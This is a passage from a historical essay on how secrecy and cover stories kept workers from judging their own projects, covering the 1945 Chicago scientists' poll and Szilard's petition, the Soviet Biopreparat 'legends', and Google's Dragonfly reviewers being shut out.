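| Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at minimum human cost to American forces | 23 | 15 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46 |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26 |
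| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the weapon publicly | 16 | 11 |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2 |

Ptak says that about 250 scientists received the question and 150 replied. Daniels put the turnout at about two-thirds of the academic staff, not counting the Argonne laboratory and the patent division, which he did not poll. He dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Ptak places the poll before the first bomb test on 16 July, which would make Thursday 12 July the most likely date. The section chiefs showed the question to people one at a time, and Daniels had every copy returned and destroyed, so the scientists had little chance to discuss it.

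Officials and journalists later disagreed about what the voters had wanted. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer, added the first two options and concluded that 61 per cent favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. In 1960 a magazine added the second and third and found that 72 per cent favoured a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. Both sums are correct. Nichols and the magazine could interpret the same 69 votes for the second option differently because nobody had defined a "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant anything from an explosion over open water to the destruction of a naval base.

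On either reading, only 15 per cent chose the option closest to what the Army did in August, but only 13 per cent chose an option that ruled out military use. Most voters wanted to give Japan a warning and a chance to surrender, and were willing to use the bomb if that failed.

### Szilard's petition

After a report went unanswered, Leo Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It received 59 signatures in Chicago, according to Szilard in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, and he rewrote it to win broader support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

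Sources count between 67 and 70 Chicago signatures on this version, and the most complete list has 70 names, including Szilard's. The total across all versions is less certain. Howard Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, went through the files at the National Archives decades later and, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, counted about 152 signers of three versions: 18 on one dated 13 July, 67 on the final Chicago text and at least 67 on an Oak Ridge text that called for a demonstration.

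Szilard (1945) told colleagues at the other sites in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He did not think a short petition could give the thorough analysis of America's postwar position that arguments about expediency would have needed. Relying on moral grounds was a sensible way to object without the facts about Japan, but it also made the petition easy to dismiss, since an official could reply that the signers did not understand the military situation.

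Security rules made signatures harder to collect. Few of the staff knew enough to consider signing (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly among those who did know, until military authorities stopped it, saying it implied the project had a usable bomb.

The petition never circulated at Los Alamos, so the staff who had heard Oppenheimer's lectures on the bomb did not get the chance to sign it. Edward Teller had a copy and meant to collect signatures, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business exerting political pressure of that kind. "We know too little about that," Teller recalled him saying. Teller later said he was ashamed that he had given in. One popular history claims that Oppenheimer banned the petition, but Gest found only that he had dissuaded Teller. The historian Martin Sherwin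 doubts that the two men disagreed. If he is right, Teller may have remembered his own part too favorably.

Szilard wanted the petition to reach Truman in a sealed envelope that only the person authorized to open the President's mail would open. His colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Nichols. On 25 July Nichols sent it to Groves, with a letter in which he claimed that the collected papers generally supported the existing plans. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was still abroad. Accounts differ on whether Stimson was back in Washington, and Gest gives both versions.

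Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing. According to a 1946 War Department memorandum, the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, and the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel. The scientists who disagreed were therefore represented by four men who had all endorsed military use.

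After the war Groves had the petition classified as secret. An officer who wrote to Szilard about it guessed that it was classified because readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. It stayed classified until 1958, and Gest found no sign that Szilard ever learned how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him.

### Would fuller knowledge have changed what they did?

Germany's surrender in May 1945 is the nearest thing to a test of whether ignorance about Germany kept scientists on the project. Every scientist who knew the project's purpose now also knew that no German bomb was coming. If ignorance had been the main reason they stayed, many should have left. Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because there was no German bomb, and he had gone five months earlier. The others kept working and tested a bomb in July.

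Rotblat often wondered why other scientists stayed on the project. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German threat disappeared, but feared for their careers if they said so. He thought that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide.

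His evidence is informal. Security officers forbade him to discuss the matter once he announced that he was leaving, so he relied on conversations from before then and from many years afterwards. But none of the reasons he recorded for staying was a continuing belief in a German bomb. Scientists who stayed out of curiosity or fear for their careers would probably not have left if they had seen the Alsos findings.

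May 1945 was also very late, which weakens the test, because the bomb was almost ready and the war with Japan gave the scientists a new reason to finish it. The same news in November 1944 would have come nearly eight months before the first detonation, and the scientists could have heard Rotblat's reasons from Rotblat himself. A few more might then have left, but probably not enough to stop the work.

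Scientists at Los Alamos knew more about the bomb than those at Chicago but protested less, so Chicago's protests don't clearly show that informed scientists acted differently. Arms Control Wonk (2011) offers a simpler explanation, that Chicago had finished its main task and its scientists had time for second thoughts. The four members of the scientific panel were better informed than almost any of their colleagues, and they advised using the bomb. But most of them were also running the work, so their advice is weak evidence of what ordinary scientists would have concluded from the same facts.

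More facts about Japan could have moved people in either direction. A petitioner who read the casualty estimates for an invasion might have withdrawn her signature, while one of the 23 people who voted for the most militarily effective use might have changed his vote after reading the intercepted messages.

Fear probably kept some objections private. In the secret ballot, 85 per cent of the voters wanted something other than immediate, unrestricted use. But only 70 people in Chicago signed the petition, equal to about 28 per cent of the 250 people Daniels polled, though the two groups did not match exactly and the petition set a different condition. Szilard's letter assured colleagues that they risked nothing worse than the displeasure of those in charge. On the same day, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser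 looking for something to use against Szilard. Later lists in the petition's file sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them had left their jobs.

This evidence suggests that fuller knowledge would mostly have changed what the scientists argued about and how early they did so. By comparison, Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, sat on the Interim Committee and knew far more about the war than anyone in Chicago. He dissented from the committee's recommendation to use the bomb without warning, resigned his post and met with Truman. He told Truman that the Navy had already blockaded Japan and that a full invasion would not be necessary. No chemist in Chicago had the information to make that argument. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the problem carefully.

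## Replacing the truth with a cover story: Soviet weapons programmes

The Chicago scientists and Ruth Huddleston, at her calutron, knew that officials were keeping facts from them. They could at least wonder what those facts were, even if it was unwise to ask. A technician who believes a good cover story, such as that she is helping to make vaccines, has no obvious gap in her knowledge to wonder about. If she notices something odd, such as a guard outside a laboratory, the story may well explain it. She may also feel better about her work than someone who has been told nothing, because whoever invents the story can choose a purpose she will approve of.

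The Soviet Union used cover stories on a very large scale to hide its biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. At about the same time, its leaders decided to expand their programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical agency founded in 1973. Its institutes followed the directives of the Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, according to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006).

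The Russian government still keeps the programme's documents classified, so most of the evidence comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) tells the story of Ken Alibek, a military doctor who joined the agency in 1975, became its first deputy chief in 1988 and left for the United States in 1992. By his count, more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

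Memoirs like Alibek's come from people with a stake in the story. A defector may be tempted to exaggerate the size of what he ran, and a scientist who stayed in Russia may be tempted to understate how much he knew. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists for their 900-page history, which let them compare such accounts. Alibek's book opens with a 1988 meeting at which he helped officers plan to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. The meeting may still have taken place, but a reader of the memoir could easily think the weapon was closer to existing than it was.

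### Two legends and a clearance

Soviet officials called a cover story a legend. Each Biopreparat institute had two, according to slides on the programme from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The open legend, meant for local people among others, was that the institute did civilian work. About 15 per cent of the work was civilian, to make this believable. The closed legend was that the institute was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Officially, only people with a special clearance knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

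The closed legend was probably better at discouraging questions. The legend could explain why each institute had two KGB departments, which a civilian laboratory would hardly need but a defence laboratory might. Zilinskas writes that a regional official who became curious about the research would hear that it was defensive and therefore secret. He could then think that he had learned the secret and had a good reason not to repeat it.

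Laboratory work did not contradict the legend either. International law allows defensive research, and Alibek points out that bacteria are grown the same way for industrial use, a vaccine or a weapon. A junior scientist could carry out an experiment without learning from it whether its stated purpose was the real one.

The existence of a real defensive programme, code-named Problem 5, must also have helped the cover story. Much of the work was done by the country's anti-plague institutes, which protected the public from dangerous diseases. Their scientists had orders to tell Biopreparat and the Defence Ministry about any especially virulent strains they found. Zilinskas's interviews suggest that these scientists, with the possible exception of some directors, did not know about the weapons programme. They rightly believed they were protecting people from disease, but they were also supplying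 the weapons laboratories. Two former anti-plague scientists say that KGB officers broke into a colleague's office safe in Rostov and stole his handwritten research notes. The officers presumably didn't ask him for the notes because that would have raised the question of who wanted them.

Nobody knows how many people worked out the real purpose. The figure for Vector counts only those with official clearance, so it is a minimum. Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought the purpose was obvious. The CISSM slides quote him as saying that anyone who did not understand what the work was for must still have had milk on his lips. But Zilinskas concluded that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians who worked on the weapons programmes were unaware of their ultimate purpose.

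Domaradskij and Zilinskas may have been thinking of different people. Domaradskij had a senior post and presumably dealt mostly with other scientists, while Zilinskas was also counting technicians and engineers in several ministries. When Alibek trained at a plant in the town of Omutninsk, the production workers thought of him and the other trainees as fancy graduates who had never got their hands dirty. He says the workers did not know what the training was really for. Many other people probably suspected the truth, and the closed legend gave them a respectable reason not to pursue the suspicion.

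### Barriers between ministries

Biopreparat was only one part of the programme. The Defence Ministry had its own institutes, the Ministry of Agriculture developed weapons against crops and livestock, and the Ministry of Health ran the anti-plague system. Scientists in one ministry rarely knew what the others were doing. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, including how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. A manager could therefore know that he was making a weapon without knowing whom it was for, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas also could not find out in a decade of research.

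Officials also kept the programme from the diplomats who had to deny its existence. Alibek sat on a Foreign Ministry commission that answered American complaints, where he and his colleagues posed as experts on biological defence. Alibek and Handelman write that nobody at the ministry, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had official knowledge of the programme. At one meeting a department chief, Nikita Smidovich, asked about an American claim that there was a weapons plant at Omutninsk. Alibek replied that the plant made pesticides. "I'm not stupid," Smidovich said. "You can at least tell us the truth." In 1990 Alibek brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, a reply to a British and American complaint. Karpov told him he knew that nothing in the reply was true.

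Neither diplomat believed the cover story, but it still worked because they only had suspicions, which they couldn't use to challenge the Defence Ministry. Subordinates had to keep up similar pretences. At Biopreparat's headquarters, everyone acted as if the secretaries knew nothing, so the secretaries left the room when a KGB officer brought in secret papers.

By 1990 only four people knew everything about the programme, according to CISSM: Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, his defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defence industry. CISSM adds in its slides that officials on the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons development, presumably did as well. Nobody outside this small group could check the work. Gorbachev himself may have known less than this suggests. In May 1990 the party secretary sent him a three-page memorandum about the programme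 that contained some false information, including a claim that the United States was doing the same thing.

### What insiders say they knew

In April 1975 a recruiter came to Tomsk, in Siberia, to interview medical students. He told Alibek that the job had something to do with biological defence. Alibek assumed that this was not the whole truth, as anyone who had grown up in the Soviet Union would, but he was 25 and too flattered to care.

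That summer, at Omutninsk, Alibek received forms stating that he would do secret research for defensive purposes. In a private five-minute conversation, a KGB officer then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons, that both the Soviet Union and the United States had signed it, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek says that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again.

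Alibek and the other trainees soon understood what they were training for, and they argued about it over drinks in the town's only restaurant. One of them, Vladimir Rumyantsev, asked how doctors could do such work. After about four months Alibek persuaded his father, a wounded war veteran, to ask the defence minister to transfer him. The minister refused, and nobody in the group left. Alibek felt trapped at first, but he also enjoyed the laboratory, and before long he was proud that the minister thought him irreplaceable.

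Other Biopreparat scientists claim that nobody told them about the treaty. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's own institutes did hear about it, according to the CISSM slides. Alibek was an army officer as well as a Biopreparat employee, so his story does not prove that his civilian colleagues are lying. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the treaty's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. A Biopreparat scientist could therefore have read about the treaty without learning that it prohibited her work. However, ignorance is also a convenient excuse, and the claim seems hard to test now.

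Many secrets spread by word of mouth. Alibek found he could learn more during a cigarette break than from a month of memos. Military scientists let things slip to Biopreparat colleagues while working together or relaxing, and Zilinskas says some of what is now known about the programme's planning comes from these conversations. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, never read the memorandum in which the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged the party leadership to use new biotechnology for weapons, but his friends at the Academy of Sciences told him what was in it.

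Gossip carried information between compartments, but mostly to people who had the right friends. It would also have been awkward to use in an objection, since anyone who repeated it might have had to say where they heard it.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In the spring of 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Alibek was in Siberia at the time and learned the story second-hand, from people who had been at the plant and officers who had run the clean-up. He heard that a technician had removed a clogged filter and that the supervisor had not recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift ran the machinery for several hours without a filter. The night-shift workers at a ceramics factory across the street fell ill within days, and nearly all died.

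Officials told residents that the deaths came from contaminated meat sold on the black market. This was easy to believe, because livestock do get anthrax and people sometimes catch it from them. The advice and measures based on this story did not protect anyone from spores in the air. Leaflets warned people to avoid unofficial food sellers, workers rounded up and killed more than a hundred stray dogs, and several meat sellers went to prison.

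The cover story may have affected medical care as well. Antibiotics work best against inhaled anthrax if patients take them before they have symptoms. A doctor who thought her patient had eaten bad meat would look for others who had eaten it, and would have no reason to look for people who had been downwind of the plant. But Alibek was told that thousands of residents received antibiotics and vaccinations soon after the first cases, a wider response than the meat story required. KGB officers posing as doctors took false death certificates to the victims' families, and much of the hospital and pathology evidence was destroyed. Even local doctors who doubted the official explanation would then have found it difficult to work out later what had happened.

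The local party chief, Boris Yeltsin, who later became president of Russia, apparently knew only that something hazardous had leaked. He ordered workers to hose down roofs, spray roads and trim trees. Alibek and Handelman argue that this stirred up the spores and caused more cases. That is possible, though some infections may have just taken longer to develop. A military official told Alibek that Yeltsin had gone to the plant and demanded to be let in, but that the defence minister had ordered him kept out.

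The Soviet government later said that 96 people had fallen ill and 66 had died. A scientist from the plant told Alibek that the toll was 105. Pyotr Burgasov, a deputy health minister who had flown to the city during the outbreak, was still defending the official story in Geneva and the United States between 1986 and 1988.

People inside the programme found out much sooner. Two months after the accident at Sverdlovsk, a colonel from headquarters mentioned it to Alibek while they were drinking vodka beside a river. Alibek begged for details. "I can't tell you if you don't already know," the colonel said, but he added that a lot of people had died. Within a year, by Alibek's account, every senior Biopreparat official knew that something terrible had happened.

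Alibek therefore had a good idea of the harm the work could do. He used what he learned about the accident to make his own plants safer. When Soviet leaders decided to move the anthrax work from Sverdlovsk to Kazakhstan, he applied to run the new plant and got the job. He still believed the Americans were doing the same work.

### The American programme that had ended

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and journalists watched its stocks being destroyed. But all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend KGB briefings where officers told them the United States was still developing such weapons. According to CISSM, the officers never presented any evidence. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were a crude appeal to patriotism.

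The claim was very hard to disprove. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviets said the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. An empty laboratory would not have reassured anyone who believed this.

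The briefings could influence even scientists who had seen through both legends. A scientist who knew he was making weapons banned by a treaty could still think of them as protection against a country that had cheated first. The KGB kept telling scientists about this threat without evidence for it, whereas Groves had kept quiet about evidence that there was no German bomb.

It isn't clear who believed the story. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials would have known that the American programme had ended, and Alibek came to the same view. These officials may not have told the generals and politicians who made the decisions. In a passage quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas argue that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States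 was doing the same. If they are right, some of the people in charge shared the false belief that kept scientists at work.

American officials had encouraged this belief. From about 1965 until mid-1971, they used double agents to give Soviet intelligence false information about American biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, this included the claim that a secret programme was continuing. FAS reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake". It may not have made much difference, though, since none of the people they interviewed had heard of it and it does not appear in any of the available Politburo documents.

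Ovchinnikov may not have cared whether the threat was real. He is supposed to have said that nobody on the party's Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, but that a single weapon would get full support, though the quotation may be apocryphal. Several former scientists said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for the scientists he favoured. If so, the national defence argument was partly a cover story told to the party leadership.

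### Two defectors

In 1989 Pasechnik went to Paris to visit a manufacturer of laboratory equipment, walked into the British embassy and asked for asylum. Alibek and the CISSM slides date the defection to October, though Zilinskas's later paper gives March. According to Alibek, nobody had defected from Biopreparat before. Some time earlier, Pasechnik had told Alibek that he would soon have to retire and did not know whether he had accomplished what he wanted, which Alibek put down to a midlife crisis.

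Pasechnik's disclosure reached very few people at first. British and American officials questioned him for months, and in May 1990 their governments complained to Moscow but said they wanted to settle the matter quietly. No newspaper named him until 1994. The Soviet leaders who received the complaint already knew about the programme, but a technician who believed one of the cover stories would have heard nothing about the disclosure.

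Biopreparat's managers decided to destroy everything related to secret work at his institute and to make the institute civilian in fact as well as in name. One of them proposed killing him, but a KGB colonel told them to stop discussing it. The agency had already written a manual of answers to questions that foreign inspectors might ask, and its employees had to memorize and help tell this cover story, whatever they believed about their work.

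The complaints did lead to inspections, and in December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet team that visited former weapons sites in the United States. He expected the Americans to deceive him. A colonel tasted the contents of one suspicious building and confirmed that they were salt for icy roads. Another officer climbed a water tower to make sure that it was one. At Pine Bluff, in Arkansas, Alibek picked up a dusty notebook from the floor of a disused building and saw that its entries dated from 1973. The visit was his first chance to check what the KGB officer had told him sixteen years earlier, that the Americans were lying, and he decided that their programme was over.

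Military members of the team saw the same buildings and disagreed. After they returned, Biopreparat director Yury Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary to the team's report, claiming that the visit had proved an American programme still existed. Alibek resigned from Biopreparat, and later in 1992 he fled to the United States with his family.

Alibek says the visit ended his belief, and it probably did matter. But Gorbachev resigned on the day Alibek got back to Moscow, and the Soviet Union was breaking up. Alibek was a Kazakh and felt like a foreigner in the new Russia. He had also submitted his resignation from the army around the time of the failed coup in August, four months before he saw any American laboratory.

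In 1992 Yeltsin, by then president, publicly admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty by running an offensive programme. Russian officials have since returned to a story very like the closed legend, saying that the programme was strictly defensive. Russians who reveal its secrets can go to prison.

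## Shutting out the reviewers: secret projects inside companies

Almost nobody was in a position to check the Soviet weapons programme. Large companies, by contrast, usually employ lawyers, security engineers and privacy specialists to look for ways that planned products could hurt someone. Most of their colleagues never see the plans and reasonably assume that these reviewers have. A manager who keeps the facts from a handful of reviewers can therefore leave thousands of employees wrongly believing that somebody is checking.

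Google's managers reportedly shut reviewers out of Dragonfly, a search engine for China. Google had run a censored search service there from 2006 to 2010, then withdrew, citing limits on free speech and attempts to hack activists' email accounts. In 2016 a few executives, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began discussing a return. The new service was an app that would hide results about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. It would also link each search to the user's phone number, so the Chinese authorities could find people who had searched for forbidden subjects.

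Most of what is known about the project comes from The Intercept, the news website that exposed it in August 2018. Its reporter, Ryan Gallagher, relied mainly on anonymous employees, and Google rarely answered his questions, so the critics' side is much better documented than the company's.

### Yonatan Zunger's privacy review

Google's legal, privacy and security teams are supposed to review every new product before launch. In January 2017 the company assigned the privacy review of Dragonfly to Yonatan Zunger, a leading engineer who had worked there for 14 years. He was later the first person directly involved in the project to speak about it under his own name, in The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*.

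At a meeting in February, executives disclosed that the service would depend on a Chinese partner with data centres probably in Beijing or Shanghai. This would make it easy for the government to obtain search records. Zunger says he told the executives that people could face interrogation or detention for looking up banned information. Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, did not think this was a good enough reason to change the plan, according to Zunger and three colleagues who were still at the company.

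Six to eight people worked on the privacy and security reviews. They wanted to know whether hackers could break into the system, whether users would control their own data, and whether it might lead users to accidentally reveal things about themselves. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard this list, he said, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger thought Beaumont wanted the review to be a formality.

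The reviewers carried on and wrote a report of more than a dozen pages. They concluded that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance. The company would find it difficult or impossible to fight government requests in court, or even to tell users what was happening to their data. The reviewers now had a good account of the harm the project could do, but they still had to get it to someone with the power to act on it.

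Zunger planned to present the report to Pichai and other senior leaders, but organizers kept postponing the meeting. It took place in late June 2017, and nobody told Zunger or the security team. He had already decided to take a job at a start-up, and he says he would probably have resigned in protest otherwise. He doesn't know what happened to the report after he left.

Other reviewers did examine some of Dragonfly's code, and they approved it after hearing that it did not involve user data, according to The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act* (2018). When they looked again after the project became public, they learned that the system would record users' searches, movements and phone numbers, and they felt that their colleagues had deliberately misled them. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned over Dragonfly but had not worked on it, told a Senate committee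 that one reviewer had described the process as "actively subverted".

### Warnings against talking

Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees, about 0.35 per cent, had been briefed on Dragonfly before August 2018. Reuters' *Google has 'no plans' to launch Chinese search engine* reports that Pichai later told Congress more than 100 people had worked on it at one point. An engineer's internal memo identified at least 215 who seemed to be working on it full-time. Pichai's figure is consistent with the memo but makes the project sound much smaller.

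Managers told some staff that they could lose their jobs if they discussed Dragonfly with colleagues outside the project. One employee said the instructions were to avoid mentioning it and "deflect questions" from teammates, according to The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018). Executives often discussed it only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings.

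The secrecy also applied inside the project. Zunger said that managers kept the teams apart and discouraged them from communicating, even about technical matters, except through Beaumont's team. This was very unusual at Google, where, he said, people on even the most confidential projects normally talked freely with each other and with senior leaders.

Google had some ordinary reasons for discretion, since it was negotiating with the Chinese government and hoped to compete with Baidu, the dominant Chinese search engine. But Zunger thought the restrictions were meant to prevent internal objections, and another employee said the leaders' biggest fear was that staff opposition would slow them down. Both were guessing at other people's motives, though they had watched those people at work. Also, if teammates are trustworthy, a rule against telling them does little to keep information from Baidu.

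BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* quotes an engineer based in Switzerland who met his vice-president to ask about the project. He was refused any information unless he first gave a verbal promise of confidentiality, much as candidates for American special access programmes must promise secrecy before they learn what a programme involves. He transferred to another team. The article also quotes a colleague who decided to leave Google partly because he had been asked to keep secrets from his coworkers.

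Staff who knew about Dragonfly could not easily find out who had approved it. Beaumont told them that Sergey Brin, the Google co-founder who had championed its 2010 withdrawal from China, had met senior Chinese officials and said he wanted to return. But the staff were forbidden to raise the subject with Brin, Pichai or other top leaders. Two of them suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented Brin's position to reassure them. In August 2018, Brin told employees that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press reported it. By then he had an obvious reason to distance himself from the project, and Pichai certainly did support it. Still, an engineer who was reassured by Brin's reported approval was not allowed to ask him whether he had given it.

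Some people may have helped build Dragonfly without knowing it existed. Poulson's job was to make searches more accurate in many languages, and Google could have used his results in the Chinese service without telling him.

### The leak and the letter

The Intercept revealed the project on 1 August 2018, and most of Google's staff learned of it from the news. Managers responded by closing off the project's documents and code. This alarmed people, because Google was known for giving new engineers access to almost all of its code on their first day. The company's leaders said nothing to the staff for about two weeks.

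Employees posted more than a thousand comments on internal forums in that time. Some of them knew things that the project's staff may not have known. One, who was born in Beijing and had worked for Google in China in 2006, argued that colleagues who hoped to fight censorship from inside the country were being naive. Hundreds of employees shared an essay by Brandon Downey, a former engineer who had worked on the earlier censored service and now apologized for it. Under the project's rules, Dragonfly staff could not have asked either man for advice unless he had been cleared to know about the project.

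About 1,400 Google employees, or 1.6 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter to the company's leaders. They complained that they did not know enough to make "ethically-informed decisions" about their projects or about whether to stay. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest* prints the text. The signers called the return to China an urgent moral question but said they were discussing its substance elsewhere. Because the letter was about secrecy, employees who hadn't made up their minds about Dragonfly could sign it.

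In the Dragonfly letter, Google employees asked for an ethics review that included ordinary employees, ombudspeople whom staff would have a say in choosing, ethical assessments of particular projects, and enough openness for each person to make "an individual ethical choice" about what to work on. Earlier in the year, more than 4,000 employees had petitioned against Project Maven, in which Google built software for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and the company had promised not to renew the contract. Two of the letter's organizers wrote to colleagues that protesting against one project after another could not be the only safeguard, because it "assumes employees know about a project to begin with".

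On 16 August Pichai told staff that Dragonfly was exploratory and in its early stages, and promised to be transparent as Google got closer to a firm plan. But in late July managers had told the project's engineers to get the app ready to launch within weeks, if Beijing approved. An engineer who had been asked to join the project looked through what they could find on the company's internal network and wrote in a memo that Pichai's statement "seems wrong". The source code dated back to May 2017 and the app looked fairly advanced.

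The memo appeared on an internal mailing list for ethical concerns on 5 September. The Intercept (2018) reports that personnel managers then ordered people who had opened or saved it to delete their copies, and put hidden trackers in the emails to see who had read the order. An employee who had read the memo said leaders had misled Dragonfly's engineers about the nature of their work, "depriving them of moral agency". This complaint is broader than the letter's because it concerns people who had been briefed. The engineers knew they were building a search engine for China but may not have known how much the Chinese partner would be able to see.

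Most of the few hundred people who knew about Dragonfly before the leak kept working on it or kept quiet. At least one refused to join and a few others left, two of them mainly over the secrecy. The majority may have approved of the project, but they had also been warned that they could lose their jobs, and they had few ways of learning whether anyone else had doubts. The 1,400 signers took much less risk, since the project was already in the newspapers and so many colleagues were signing with them.

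### The search records from 265.com

To censor its results, Google had to know what people in China searched for and which websites the government blocked. Google already owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory with a search box. The site sent visitors' queries to Baidu, but Google apparently recorded them first. Dragonfly's engineers took samples of these queries and looked at the websites Google would have shown in response. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to check which of those sites the government blocked, and compiled a list of thousands for the app to leave out.

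Google restricts the analysis of people's search queries and requires its privacy team to review it. The privacy team learned that Dragonfly's engineers were using data from 265.com only when The Intercept reported it publicly in August. Team members confronted the executives in charge of Dragonfly, and after a series of discussions the executives told the engineers to stop using the data, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*. The engineers had to switch to Chinese-language queries from countries such as the United States and Malaysia. People there search for different things, so the results were a poor guide to what users in China would want.

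Zunger's report had little visible effect, but the privacy team's complaint stopped part of the work within months. One likely reason is that executives could treat his report as an opinion about the risks of doing business in China and weigh those risks differently. It was much harder to dispute the privacy team's complaint that engineers had broken a company rule. Another likely reason is that reporters and members of Congress were watching by the autumn of 2018.

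### Deliberate concealment or poor communication?

After Zunger's account appeared in November 2018, Google denied that it had shut anyone out. A spokeswoman said the company had consulted many privacy and security engineers. She added that a full privacy review was required before any launch, but that Dragonfly had never got that far. Heather Adkins, a director of security and privacy who had worked on the project, said she "saw no sidelining whatsoever". Both statements appear in MacSurfer's copy of a CNET article, *Google excluded privacy team from Dragonfly China project, report says*.

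Caesar Sengupta, another Google executive, also denied the sidelining and praised Beaumont's integrity. Gallagher (2018), in *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, pointed out that Sengupta mentioned having worked on Dragonfly but not that he had helped to lead it. Adkins's denial is harder to dismiss, because security and privacy were her own field. But she and Zunger were each describing their own experience, and his was mostly from the first half of 2017. Managers may have welcomed some reviewers and avoided others.

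The company's point about timing has some merit, because nobody can skip a review that isn't due yet. But if Beijing had approved the project, the final review would have come when the app was finished, the government was waiting and a launch was planned within weeks. The reviewers could still have said no, but it would have been much harder than in early 2017, when Zunger was raising the same problems.

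Some of the exclusions could have been accidents. Zunger believed the organizers of the June 2017 meeting left him out on purpose, but they may have known he was leaving and seen no need to invite him. That would not explain why they also left out the security team. The engineers who used 265.com may have assumed somebody had cleared it with the privacy team, particularly because Google owned the site.

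Even the false assurance about user data has a possible innocent explanation. An engineer could have said truthfully that one component handled no personal information, and a reviewer who could not see the rest of the system might have thought this described the whole. The reviewers, who knew the code and the people, did not believe this had happened. No published documents or replies from the engineers settle the question.

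It is also hard to say what Keith Enright knew. Google made him its chief privacy officer on 24 September 2018, after years as one of its privacy lawyers. Two days later, CBS News reports, he told senators that he was "not clear on the contours" of Dragonfly, which had been in the news for eight weeks. He may not have been told much, or he may have been choosing his words carefully in front of a hostile committee.

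If the sources are right, though, the warnings about dismissal, the instructions to deflect questions and the separation of the teams were deliberate. These measures would also have made honest mistakes more common. An engineer who has been discouraged from talking to people outside her team is less likely to hear that a dataset needs approval, and a privacy reviewer is less likely to hear that she is using it. Beaumont's restrictions could have kept the privacy team from learning about 265.com even if he did not hide it from them himself.

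If the problem with 265.com was an oversight, automatically notifying the privacy team whenever someone requested search records would probably have prevented it. But a notice would not stop a manager from describing a system falsely or holding the decisive meeting without the reviewers.

### What ended Dragonfly

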